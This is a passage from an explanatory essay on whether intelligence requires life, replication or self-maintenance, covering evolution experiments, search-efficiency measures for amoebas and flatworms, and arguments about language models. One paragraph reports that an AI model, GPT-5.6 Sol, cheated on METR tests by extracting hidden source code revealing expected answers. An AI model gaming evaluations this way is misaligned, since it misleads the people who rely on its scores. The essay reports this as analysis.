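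| BFF soup | Interactions between random programs | None | Replication |
| Z80 niches | Interactions between random programs | Rewards for calculating polynomials | Replication and problem-solving in one domain |
| Atari and robots | Built into the system | Rules for death and energy | Skill in one environment per population |
| Simulated extinctions | Built into the system | Niches based on where robots finished | More varied offspring and better movement |

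None of these experiments produced cross-domain ability, and the differences between them suggest what was missing. The replicators first need problems that information can help to solve. Copying faster was enough in Spiegelman's tubes, and overwriting the partner was enough in BFF, so machinery for sensing or prediction would only have slowed the replicators down. They also need to be able to reach a solution through steps that are useful or at least survivable, since Avida's populations failed without intermediate rewards. Finally, they need spare capacity, because a program that uses all its bytes to copy itself has no room for anything else, even if it would benefit greatly.

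These conditions can produce a specialist, but breadth probably also requires the changing conditions that Bruiger described and some way of learning during a lifetime. The programs in these experiments could survive without this because their environments hardly changed, or changed slowly enough for mutation to keep up. Schmidgall and Hays propose adding such learning as a next step, with evolution shaping how the organisms learn. This would bring the experiments closer to the nested loops of evolution and learning that Lee describes in animals.

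The absence of general intelligence in these experiments is only weak evidence against the origin claim. An Avida run lasted about 16,000 generations of the ancestor, in a world with room for 3,600 programs, and the Z80 programs had 32 bytes each. Life on Earth took billions of years and far larger populations to produce animals that could reason about unfamiliar problems.

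## Are natural selection and single cells intelligent?

Yudkowsky denies that natural selection is intelligent, mainly because that process is so slow. He thinks it works across domains almost as well as humans do, since it acts on any chain of cause and effect through which a gene helps or hinders its own spread, whether the gene changes the shape of a wing, the taste of a berry or the way a bee builds. But it has to run every experiment for real, while people can reason about whole classes of designs at once. He quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years. Yudkowsky therefore calls evolution "the degenerate case of design with intelligence equal to zero".

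Yudkowsky thinks evolution need not be clever itself to have produced human brains, because the process and its product are separate levels. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, and evolution can likewise produce reasoning without doing any. The two levels also optimise for different things. Humans are good at getting what they want, which often isn't more descendants, and Yudkowsky remarks that evolution may have doomed DNA by producing us.

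### How evolution improves its own search

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that although simple mutation and selection are slow and blind, most of evolution is no longer so simple, because it has produced better ways of searching. Transposons, stretches of DNA that move around the genome, can alter several genes in one step. Some organisms mutate faster under stress, when their present design is failing. Sex combines mutations that arose in different lineages. If one mutation protects against cold and another against a parasite, an asexual population has to wait for both to occur in the same line of descent, while a sexual population can bring them together in a few generations. The reader concluded that evolution learns how to learn, and that this is a kind of intelligence quite unlike ours.

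Yudkowsky had already accepted part of this, since he treats sex as a change in the structure of the optimisation process. Another reader added that brains also take part in the process. An animal that inspects several suitors and picks one does some of the selecting, and does it less blindly than frost or hunger.

These examples show that the search has improved, but not that selection improved it for the sake of later benefits. A trait spreads when it helps its bearers now. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) note that a change in how embryos develop might make later adaptation easier, but seems equally likely to make it harder, unless some higher-level process favours lineages that adapt well in the long run. They report the conventional view that selection cannot prepare organisms for environments in which it has not yet acted. According to *Quality Evolvability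 ES* (2021), it is unclear whether evolvability evolves at all. For instance, cells may mutate faster under stress only because starvation leaves them less energy to repair their DNA.

### Learning without foresight

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, compare this puzzle with one that learning theory can explain. A child can recognise a dog she has never seen before because it shares features with dogs she has seen. She needs no foresight, so long as the future resembles the past in some respect. Watson and Szathmáry argue that evolution can exploit such resemblances too.

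It could do so through the way bodies develop. Suppose the lengths of an animal's front and hind legs vary independently, and the climate alternately favours long-legged and short-legged animals. An animal with mismatched legs does badly in either climate. A gene that makes the two pairs grow to matching lengths will tend to spread, because more of its carriers' offspring have matching legs. After many changes of climate, a single mutation usually lengthens or shortens all four legs at once. If a new environment then favours longer legs than any earlier one did, suitable variants appear quickly.

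*Evolutionary Connectionism* cites a genetic analysis by Pavlicev and colleagues, which found that two traits evolved a positive correlation when selection favoured them together, and a negative correlation when it favoured one and opposed the other. Some simple neural networks learn by an equivalent rule, which strengthens the connection between units whose joint activity brings a reward.

Learners can also fail to generalise. A student who memorises the answers to past examination papers does badly when the questions change. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, ask when selection will discover deep regularities and when it will produce quick fixes that suit only past environments. An earlier version, *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015), reports that if the environment changes very slowly, organisms adapt to the present one as though it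 were permanent, but over a wide range of faster rates they retain information about several environments. Noise in the environment can also help, as can a penalty for each interaction between genes. Engineers similarly add noise to training data or penalise complicated models. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, gives the example of a nervous system that might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or might recognise what all snakes have in common.

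Watson's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. In the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), he compares evolution to covering a picture by folding paper. A solver can cover the picture little by little with folds that make triangles, but can never finish with folds that make long thin rectangles. Evolution also needs suitable building blocks. In The Conversation's *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2016), Watson suggests that evolution "was very smart" to have found building blocks that make a problem like producing an eye look easy. People usually infer instead that a stupid process was sufficient, because small improvements were enough to produce the eye.

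The eye alone cannot support this, because we notice the problems that evolution solved and seldom those for which it had the wrong building blocks. The argument needs evidence that earlier selection improved the building blocks, which the models of correlated traits supply in simple cases. But a process can learn and still be very wasteful, and everything natural selection learns takes many generations of lives. The models count against the idea that selection can never get better at finding designs, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's comparison with the graduate student. They matter more for Chollet's definition. If evolved correlations reduce the experience that each new design requires, natural selection deserves a higher score under that definition than its slow start suggests.

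### Search efficiency in amoebas and flatworms

Deciding how wasteful a search is requires a scale. In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed one for living things of any size. They start from William James's description of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's account of problem-solving as search. A problem space, in their version, consists of the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the constraints on those moves, a way of evaluating states, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the system in effect looks ahead. Search efficiency is:

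K = log₁₀(τ_blind ÷ τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the average cost at which the system reaches its goal, and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk with the same moves, constraints and cost per move. A system scores 0 if it does no better than chance, and 3 if its average cost is a thousandth of the random walk's. Multiplying K by 3.32 converts it to bits.

Their single-celled example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. It has to travel about 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, to reach a patch of nutrients. Without a gradient to follow, it wanders at a rate of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 seconds for blind search. An amoeba that follows the gradient takes about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster. This makes K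 about 2.2 to 2.3, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits.

The other example is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept worms in a solution of barium chloride, which interferes with the electrical signals between their cells. About 83 per cent lost their heads within 72 hours. By day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated barium, which flatworms do not typically encounter. The tolerance was not genetic. It disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, and a second dose then destroyed the head within a day. In the tolerant heads, the activity of about 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences had risen or fallen.

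Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing one particular set of ten among these 2,700 genes. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten. They imagine 100,000 stem cells, each trying a new set every 30 hours, which is how long such a cell takes to divide. Trying every set once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years. The worm's 37 days come to 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so it is roughly 10²¹ (a sextillion) times faster. K is about 21, or 70 bits. (One sentence of the paper puts the saving at ten-billion-fold, which does not fit this calculation.)

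### What the likeness to optimisation power shows

If one random attempt in 1,024 would succeed, blind search needs 1,024 attempts on average. The base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10, so a success represents 10 bits of optimisation power. A system that needs eight attempts uses 1/128 as many, a saving of 7 bits. When blind search consists of independent guesses that each use the same amount of resources, search efficiency is therefore optimisation power minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of guesses the system could have made with the resources it used.

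This avoids Hanson's objection to dividing bits by resources, because it compares the resources needed to reach the same result in two ways. The same comparison with blind guessing put Yudkowsky's two minds 39 bits apart. A measure designed for cells thus agrees closely with one designed for artificial minds, and neither involves neurons, survival or copying.

K does not measure breadth, because each value applies to only one problem space. An amoeba that follows one chemical well may be hopeless at everything else. Chis-Ciure and Levin add the K values for separate stages of a search, on the condition that the reductions in steps multiply, but often they don't. Suppose an agent does two tasks in sequence, taking 100 steps for the first and 50 for the second, when blind search would take 1,000 steps for each. The agent cuts the steps by a factor of 10 on the first task and 20 on the second,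 but the total falls from 2,000 to 150, a factor of about 13 rather than 200.

The results also depend on the baseline, as they did for the tidy robot, and Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model". Both amoeba rows and the first flatworm row in the table are theirs. The other rows repeat their flatworm calculation with different numbers of genes.

| Case | Assumption about blind search | Saving | Bits |
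|---|---|---|---|
| Amoeba | Time is distance squared divided by the rate of wandering | 150 to 200 times | 7.2 to 7.6 |
| Amoeba | Half that time, by another common formula | 75 to 100 times | 6.2 to 6.6 |
| Flatworm | Ten genes out of 2,700 must change | 10²¹ times | About 70 |
| Flatworm | Ten out of 138,026 | 2 × 10³⁸ times | About 127 |
| Flatworm | Five out of 2,700 | 400 million times | About 29 |
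| Flatworm | Two out of 2,700 | 1.2 times | 0.3 |

If two genes were enough, blind search would take about 46 days, not much longer than the worm takes. The assumption of ten genes, which Chis-Ciure and Levin call very conservative, is conservative only if tolerance needs at least ten changes. Inhibiting one type of ion channel, TRPM, removes the tolerance, which suggests that this channel is necessary but doesn't show how many others are. The calculation also assumes that only one set of genes works. If a million sets did, the score would fall by 20 bits.

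The amoeba's figure is steadier, but it also depends on the choice of baseline. The formula estimates how long a wandering cell takes to get 100 micrometres from its starting point in any direction. Finding one particular patch takes longer, by an amount that depends on the size of the dish.

Natural selection scores far above zero on the same scale. If an organism had 100 genes, each either on or off, and every correctly set gene improved its chances, guessing whole genomes would take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts on average. Changing one gene at a time from a random genome and keeping only the improvements would take about 450 attempts, a saving of 91 bits. An engineer who could deduce the correct genome and build it on the first attempt would save 100 bits.

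Real genes interact, so evolution's search is seldom this easy. But the example shows that K and Yudkowsky's scale have different zero points. K is zero for random search, while Yudkowsky puts zero at the simplest process that accumulates improvements. Only 9 bits separate evolution from the engineer here, but that is a 450-fold difference in the number of organisms that have to live and die.

### Whether skilled search is enough

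Even a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has a positive K, because it gets there far sooner than it would by moving at random, yet nobody calls it intelligent. The marble cannot get round a barrier, so James's phrase about variable means would exclude it, but the formula for K does not measure that ability.

The flatworm does better by James's standard. Researchers can use a drug to alter the electrical pattern in a worm's tissues. The worm still has one head and looks normal, but when cut it regrows with two heads, and it does so again after later cuts. The pattern therefore stores a target that differs from the worm's present shape, and a small change to the pattern redirects the whole process of regrowth, a property Flint calls retargetability.

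Some critics, such as the philosopher Fred Adams, require more than this for cognition. Adams requires representations that are about something, present it in one way rather than another, and can be false. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the worm's stored pattern has these features in a basic form, since it represents a body that does not yet exist and can lead to the wrong one. They concede that a high K alone is not enough for cognition in Adams's sense.

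The evidence for learning in single cells is weaker. Loy and colleagues reviewed more than a century of work on associative learning, the kind Pavlov studied in dogs, and found clear limits in single-celled organisms and some results that failed to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult but remain optimistic. The amoeba is therefore a good example of efficient search in one domain, which makes it at most slightly intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition.

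### A physical measure of intelligence

Search also costs energy. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, builds on Landauer's principle, according to which erasing information always gives off at least a small amount of heat. He defines intelligence as:

χ = W ÷ I

W is the work that a system brings about in its surroundings, and I is the information that it processes irreversibly, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a system brings about 300 joules of work while irreversibly processing 100 nats, χ is 3 joules per nat. W excludes any work that would have happened if the system had been passive, so the work done by an avalanche doesn't count towards the W of someone who only watches it.

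Fagan counts everything an action sets off, because a single flipped bit can start a large machine. By this measure, someone who burned down a forest by carelessly dropping a match would score very highly. He therefore adds a version that counts only work towards a goal. This excludes the accidental fire, but someone outside the system has to specify the goal, as in Legg and Hutter's framework.

Fagan identifies the agent with the smallest boundary that maximises both its efficiency and a companion quantity for preserved information, which he calls consciousness in a purely operational sense. In principle, this could settle whether single cells or the whole worm carry out regeneration. But because the boundary isn't fixed in advance, every system is measured at the boundary that gives it the highest scores.

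Emergence is then the difference between two measurements. Suppose that two cells, acting separately, bring about 20 units of work while processing 10 nats, a ratio of 2. When they exchange signals, they bring about 60 units while processing 20 nats, a ratio of 3. The increase of 1 is the emergent intelligence. It may appear quickly, through better coordination, or slowly, as the cells build up a memory that saves them from processing the same information again. This is weak emergence, and it partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about the word because it refers to a definite quantity here, although that quantity doesn't explain why exchanging signals helped.

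In other cases, the parts form a new system with a new boundary. Fagan's examples are endosymbiosis, in which one cell comes to live inside another, and sexual reproduction. Efficiencies are harder to compare in these cases because Fagan requires both measurements to use the same boundary, which is impossible once the boundary has moved. The requirement is meant to ensure that a difference reflects a real gain and not a change of description. Fagan assumes that efficiency rises in such cases, but this has to be shown for each one, as it does for Agüera y Arcas's mergers.

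Fagan also conjectures that intelligence would arise even without replication. Systems driven by a steep difference in energy tend to form structures that use up that difference faster, as a heated fluid forms circulating currents. Where resources are scarce or direct routes are blocked, he argues, the most effective structures are those that predict and control. But heated fluids do not plan, and Fagan has to explain why every known system that plans is a replicator or the product of one. The paper's applications of the framework to gravity and quantum measurement are even more speculative.

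### A capacity and its history

The two families are closer than their slogans suggest, because proponents of the biological accounts often argue that something is intelligent by appealing to what it can do. Chis-Ciure and Levin study organisms, but a computer program could also have a value of K. Watson and Szathmáry base their case for evolution's intelligence on its ability to generalise from experience, which Chollet looks for in machines, rather than on the number of offspring it has produced.

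An account of a capacity describes what a system can achieve and the resources it uses to do so, while its history explains why the system exists and why it has these abilities and not others. A complete explanation of an amoeba needs both, including the fact that it follows cyclic AMP well because its ancestors benefited from doing so. Yudkowsky can agree with this, since he accepts the origin claim.

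Replication may be part of how some minds work. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* points out that a Darwinian process needs only replicating units, inherited variation and selection, whatever the units are made of. The immune system runs such a process, and the paper explores whether brains do too, by copying and selecting patterns of neural activity. If they do, thinking would resemble evolution at high speed. But that would not support the identity claim, because a system that got the same results with the same resources by another method would be equally capable.

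The flatworm also shows that a capacity can extend beyond the problems that produced it. Its ancestors needed to regulate the voltage of their cells, and this general ability apparently enabled the worm to cope with barium. The worm's history explains why it has the ability, but measuring how far the ability extends requires new problems. This is hard to reconcile with the identity claim, which counts an ability as intelligence only if it contributes to survival and copying. It is less of a problem for the requirement claim, which concerns what a system must do now to be intelligent, whatever its ancestors went through.

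## Can a system with nothing to lose be intelligent?

Language models are the hardest test for the requirement claim, that only a system that must maintain or replicate itself can be intelligent. A model starts as a network with random settings. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the settings to reduce its errors. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded responses more likely and others less likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes this as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. Unlike an organism, though, a model that loses electricity stops and does nothing to get it back.

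### Goals of one's own

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) accepts that algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn, at least in ways that people can write down as formal rules. He denies that they can use common sense, set their own goals, cope with ambiguity or find new ways to represent what they know. He thinks general intelligence requires all these abilities.

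In his view, organisms have goals of their own because they produce themselves, while an algorithm's goal always comes from outside, even one as general as completing phrases in a language. He also points out that a cell's instructions and its machinery make each other, whereas a program doesn't build the computer it runs on. A robot body would not change this, because engineers would still have to supply the sensors and motors.

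Jaeger also uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, a target and a set of possible moves. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and somebody has to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it, which means picking out the relevant facts. But the search for those facts needs limits, and setting the limits requires another judgement of relevance, and so on without end. Jaeger thinks organisms avoid this regress because some things, such as food and poison, matter to their survival, and even a bacterium can tell these two apart.

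The bacterium inherited its filter for what is relevant from selection among its ancestors rather than working it out itself, so it is a weaker example than it looks. Training might give a model a similar filter, and Heylighen, who agrees with Jaeger about self-production, thinks it has. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many for any computer to evaluate. A language model is limited to the likely continuations, which depend on what human authors found worth writing. Heylighen concludes that models have no goals of their own, yet he credits them with "remarkable intelligence".

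Jaeger's point about goals depends more on his definition. He includes setting one's own goals among the requirements for general intelligence, so a system that works only towards other people's goals doesn't qualify. He chose the requirements to capture the everyday meaning of the term, but people don't ordinarily judge a translator's intelligence by whether she chose the text.

### The argument from complex systems

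Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, set a lower standard and still conclude that no machine can meet it. They borrow the standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in changing environments and sense them well enough for "the necessary maintenance of life and reproduction". This requires roughly the intelligence of an insect.

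Landgrebe and Smith argue that the environment consists largely of complex systems, such as animals, weather and traffic. The variables that describe a complex system can change, as when a child learns to swim and can do things that no earlier description of her covered. Its behaviour also varies with context and follows no stable statistical pattern, however long anyone watches. But a mathematical model needs a fixed set of variables, and machine learning needs samples that represent what the machine will meet later. Since every computer program is a mathematical model, they conclude that no program can cope with a natural environment.

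This shows that no program can model such an environment exactly. But a bee copes with a meadow without an exact model of it, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves note that people predict one another badly. They would need to show that a machine's approximations must always be worse than an insect's, and the limits on exact modelling don't establish that.

They also object that Legg and Hutter's formula treats the environment as static, so it cannot describe a predator that follows its prey. This misreads the framework, in which the environment is a program that responds to everything the agent does and can include a fleeing animal.

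Some of Landgrebe and Smith's claims could be tested. They thought machine learning could never produce a real conversation, and observed that chatbots still struggled to book a flight. They also expected a self-driving car in central San Francisco to keep meeting situations missing from its training data. Five years later, Heylighen treats long conversations with models on almost any subject as routine, and Waymo carries paying passengers around San Francisco without a driver. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that such systems still make mistakes no person would make. That is true, but a system can occasionally make strange mistakes and still be very competent.

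Landgrebe and Smith also don't think people could evolve an intelligent machine. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that if evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce it too. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody understands evolutionary pressure well enough to imitate it, and that anyone who did could build an intelligent machine directly, which would be easier. The experiments with self-copying programs produced only specialists, which gives some support to the first part of this answer. But developers have since given networks much broader abilities by training them on text, without imitating evolution as a whole.

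### Nothing to preserve

Slater (2025), in *Is AI Intelligent?*, makes the argument from stakes most directly. He treats consciousness as a unified internal state that orients a system towards the world, and leaves aside whether it involves subjective experience. He argues that this state evolved before intelligence, and that intelligence consists in using it to choose between possible futures. Because current AI has no lasting internal condition that it must preserve, he argues, it has no goals grounded in values of its own and is not intelligent in what he calls the strong, agentic sense.

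Even if consciousness came first in animals, which Slater admits the evidence doesn't prove, other intelligent systems might not need it. Humans' ancestors had backbones long before humans did algebra, but a system doesn't need a backbone to do algebra. Slater's six-level scale also places all current AI at level 0, so a simple classifier ranks with a model that can prove theorems, and both rank below a reptile. The scale may be useful for describing kinds of mind, but it cannot explain why the model can do so much more than the classifier.

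*Justice After Identity* (2026) also describes current models as lacking "durable stakes", but links this to their apparent impartiality and expects it to change as developers give agents memory and long-term objectives. That a chatbot waits for a prompt is also weak evidence of what machines can do. *Against Coercion* (2026) says chatbots are passive because engineers designed them to answer requests, and notes that newer agents monitor their surroundings and plan over many steps.

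Having something to lose might also make a system curious. Humans and some other animals explore the unknown without any external reward, and current AI doesn't seem to. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) leaves open whether general intelligence needs such a motive or whether other mechanisms could produce the same exploration.

Suppose a company arranges to delete a model unless it earns enough to pay for its electricity. The model now has something to lose, but its answers will be no better the next day. Jaeger could reply that the model still would not produce itself. But then the risk of loss does not matter, and he has to explain what self-production adds to a system's abilities. His answer is that self-production makes some things relevant to the system and others not, which leads back to whether training can do the same.

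### Results on tasks with checkable answers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. METR's tasks are self-contained software problems, unlike most jobs, so this does not mean that the model could replace somebody for two working days.

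METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. No model reached the required standard on work that calls for judgement.

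The results also depend on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It didn't produce the solution the testers wanted, but it steered effectively towards a high score. This is awkward for Jaeger's view that an algorithm cannot change its frame of reference, because the model used something the testers had not meant to be part of the problem. He could reply that the hidden code was still in the model's digital world.

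FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, which contains the hardest, research-level problems. The same model solved only two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, within a fixed budget. The main difference is that the FrontierMath problems already had known answers, whereas the Erdős problems had no known solution despite earlier attempts. Two solutions are therefore more impressive than a rate of 3 per cent suggests, provided that nobody had already published them in an overlooked paper.

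These results refute the view that a system without self-maintenance can have only trivial abilities. They are consistent with Jaeger's view, since he already accepted that algorithms outperform people at well-defined tasks, such as long mathematical proofs. He needs evidence from work in which the problem itself is unclear.

### Results on less tidy work

Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes one attempt to provide such evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave AI agents realistic tasks in 11 fields, with up to eight hours for each task. In the finance tasks, an agent had to find the relevant information among thousands of files. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra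 in some fields, though this would not explain the results in law.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons overstate what models can do in practice. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons for real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

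Other evidence is more favourable to the models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Research is far less tidy than a benchmark, but the estimate doesn't show how often the models, rather than people, chose the research questions.

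Models can also pick out relevant facts with some reliability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which a model must decide which figures to use from real spreadsheets and reports. One question is what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A careful analyst would do much better, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing can be relevant to an algorithm.

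### Borrowed intelligence

Lee responds to results like these by arguing that machines are surrogates for human intelligence. Language models make this more plausible than Deep Blue did, because they learn nearly everything from text that people wrote. On this view, a model that proves a theorem displays the intelligence of generations of mathematicians, much as a recording displays a pianist's talent.

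Comparing a model to a recording would be fair if models only repeated answers. Original problems are meant to rule this out, and solving an open problem rules it out more firmly, because there is no known answer to repeat. A model may still borrow its methods, but so does a student who uses calculus without having invented it, and her teachers judge her by what she can do with it.

Heylighen's account suggests that models also depend on living authors for their ability to recognise what is relevant, because those authors cared about it first. This is a good argument for a broad version of the origin claim, in which machine intelligence also descends from replicators under stress, through their writing. It doesn't support the requirement claim, since a model that has acquired this ability can use it without needing to survive.

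Machines can learn some skills without borrowing them from people. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. But people supplied the rules and the goal of winning, and it could play only board games.

### The cost of data and computation

Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's definition can state the complaint about borrowing more precisely. The definition requires intelligence to be efficient, and language models use far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A person who read 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would get through about 5 billion words in 80 years, while developers train large models on trillions. This also counts heavily against the models by Chollet's measure.

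Computation is harder to judge, because a developer trains a model once and then runs it many times. Suppose training cost $1 billion and the model did 10 billion tasks. Training would then add only ten cents to the cost of each task, and the cost of running the model may matter more. On the SemiAnalysis test, Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed slightly fewer tasks, 10.9 per cent, but cost an average of $16.29 per task. If these averages include failures, each success cost about $430 with Opus 5.5 and about $150 with Carbon. Because Opus 5.5 completed more tasks but cost more per success, neither is plainly the more intelligent on this test.

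Counting the resources used in human evolution doesn't settle the comparison in the models' favour. A model's training text came from people with evolved brains, so a full account would add those resources to the model's total as well. By that reckoning, a model can never have required fewer resources than the people it learned from, and the same is true of any student and her teachers.

Under the efficiency clause, current models therefore count as less intelligent, but still intelligent to some degree. The clause also gives no special status to life. The objection would not apply to a machine that learned as much as a child does from as little text, even if it had nothing to lose.

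### Sudden abilities in larger models

AI researchers also use "emergence" in a sense unrelated to replication. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces this use to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) got 1 per cent of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

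In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the measure can create the jump. The test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose that every answer has three digits and a model is equally likely to get each of them right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then the cube of its chance of getting one digit right, so one can work backwards from the scores:

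| Parameters | Whole answers correct | Implied share of digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The step from 6 to 13 billion is about one doubling, and the step from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. The share of whole answers correct rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling in the first step and 19 in the second, which looks like a sudden gain. The share of digits correct rises by about 19 points per doubling in the first step and 13 in the second, so progress slows slightly on that measure.

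Schaeffer and colleagues found that such changes of measure made the improvement smooth for some of the abilities, though other researchers doubt that this works for all of them. The measure that shows the jump is sometimes the right one. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, so a steady improvement in the accuracy of each digit can still make a model suddenly more useful. Another proposed explanation is that larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt, which would improve many abilities at once.

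None of this supports the biological accounts, because the larger model didn't outcompete the smaller one for food and neither model copied itself. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (Li, Ren and Lu, 2026) accordingly distinguishes abilities that appear with scale, as in language models, from those that arise through self-organisation and local interactions, as in an ant colony.

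### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues call a property emergent when it allows a simpler description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. To show that a language model's ability is emergent, they think researchers would have to look for new and simpler variables inside the network that explain it, rather than for a jump in scores.

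They are especially cautious about calling abilities emergent in systems that learn. A crystal's electrical properties come from simple interactions between simple atoms, and nobody set out to produce them. A language model takes in vast amounts of structured knowledge, and training adjusts every part of the model. If training in effect programs an ability into the network, the ability isn't emergent, even if it appears suddenly once the network has learned the last component it needs.

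One of their better candidates is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It saw only lists of moves, but researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, which would make it less of a simplification. The evidence that the network used this representation to predict moves was also weak.

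Even a truly emergent capability would not be enough for emergent intelligence. Calculators outperform everyone at arithmetic, but nobody calls them intelligent because they cannot adapt a method to a new purpose. Physicists did this when they applied the idea of a force that weakens with the square of the distance to gravity, electricity and, by analogy, sound. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and suspect that language models do more with more, citing the enormous complexity of the mechanisms behind even simple responses and the energy that models use.

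Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned pairs of symbols whose meaning depended on a hidden context. Both could learn the task by trial and error, and their brains developed a similar pattern of activity. A person who was told the rule developed that pattern within minutes. They say that nobody has shown anything equivalent in a language model. Models do change their behaviour at once when a prompt explains a new task, but their weights stay fixed. It would take experiments to find out whether their internal activity reorganises as it does in people.

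This is a stronger case against current models than the arguments from life, because it concerns how the models work and can be tested. But Krakauer and colleagues, writing in 2025, gave no measurements of how much data or computation a model uses for a given result. Some newer evidence points the other way. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, although it used specialised software and the puzzles are much simpler than the real world. Krakauer and colleagues' standard does not require an intelligent system to be alive, so a machine that used less data and computation could meet it.

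### A question of fact or of wording

Most of the dispute over the requirement claim is about how to use the word "intelligence". Jaeger and Heylighen agree that language models don't produce themselves, that their goals come from people, and that they learned from human text. Jaeger concludes that "intelligence" is the wrong category for them and would rather call the whole field algorithmic mimicry, while Heylighen calls them remarkably intelligent. Further tests of a model's abilities wouldn't settle this, because neither of them is wrong about what current models are.

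The two sides also disagree about a matter of fact. Jaeger predicts that algorithms will not compete with people where someone has to decide what the problem is, and that larger models and more data will not change this. The poor results on realistic finance and legal tasks fit this prediction. They also fit a simpler explanation, that developers have trained models mostly on tasks with checkable answers because those are the easiest to reward.

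If the weakness comes from having nothing to lose, it should persist however well developers train their models, but if it comes from the choice of training tasks, it should shrink as they find ways to reward good judgement. Naam's finding that progress on real work is slower than on benchmarks gives Jaeger's argument some support. However, models are still improving on real work, and his argument implies that this improvement should stop well short of human ability.

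## What each account predicts about the goals of capable systems

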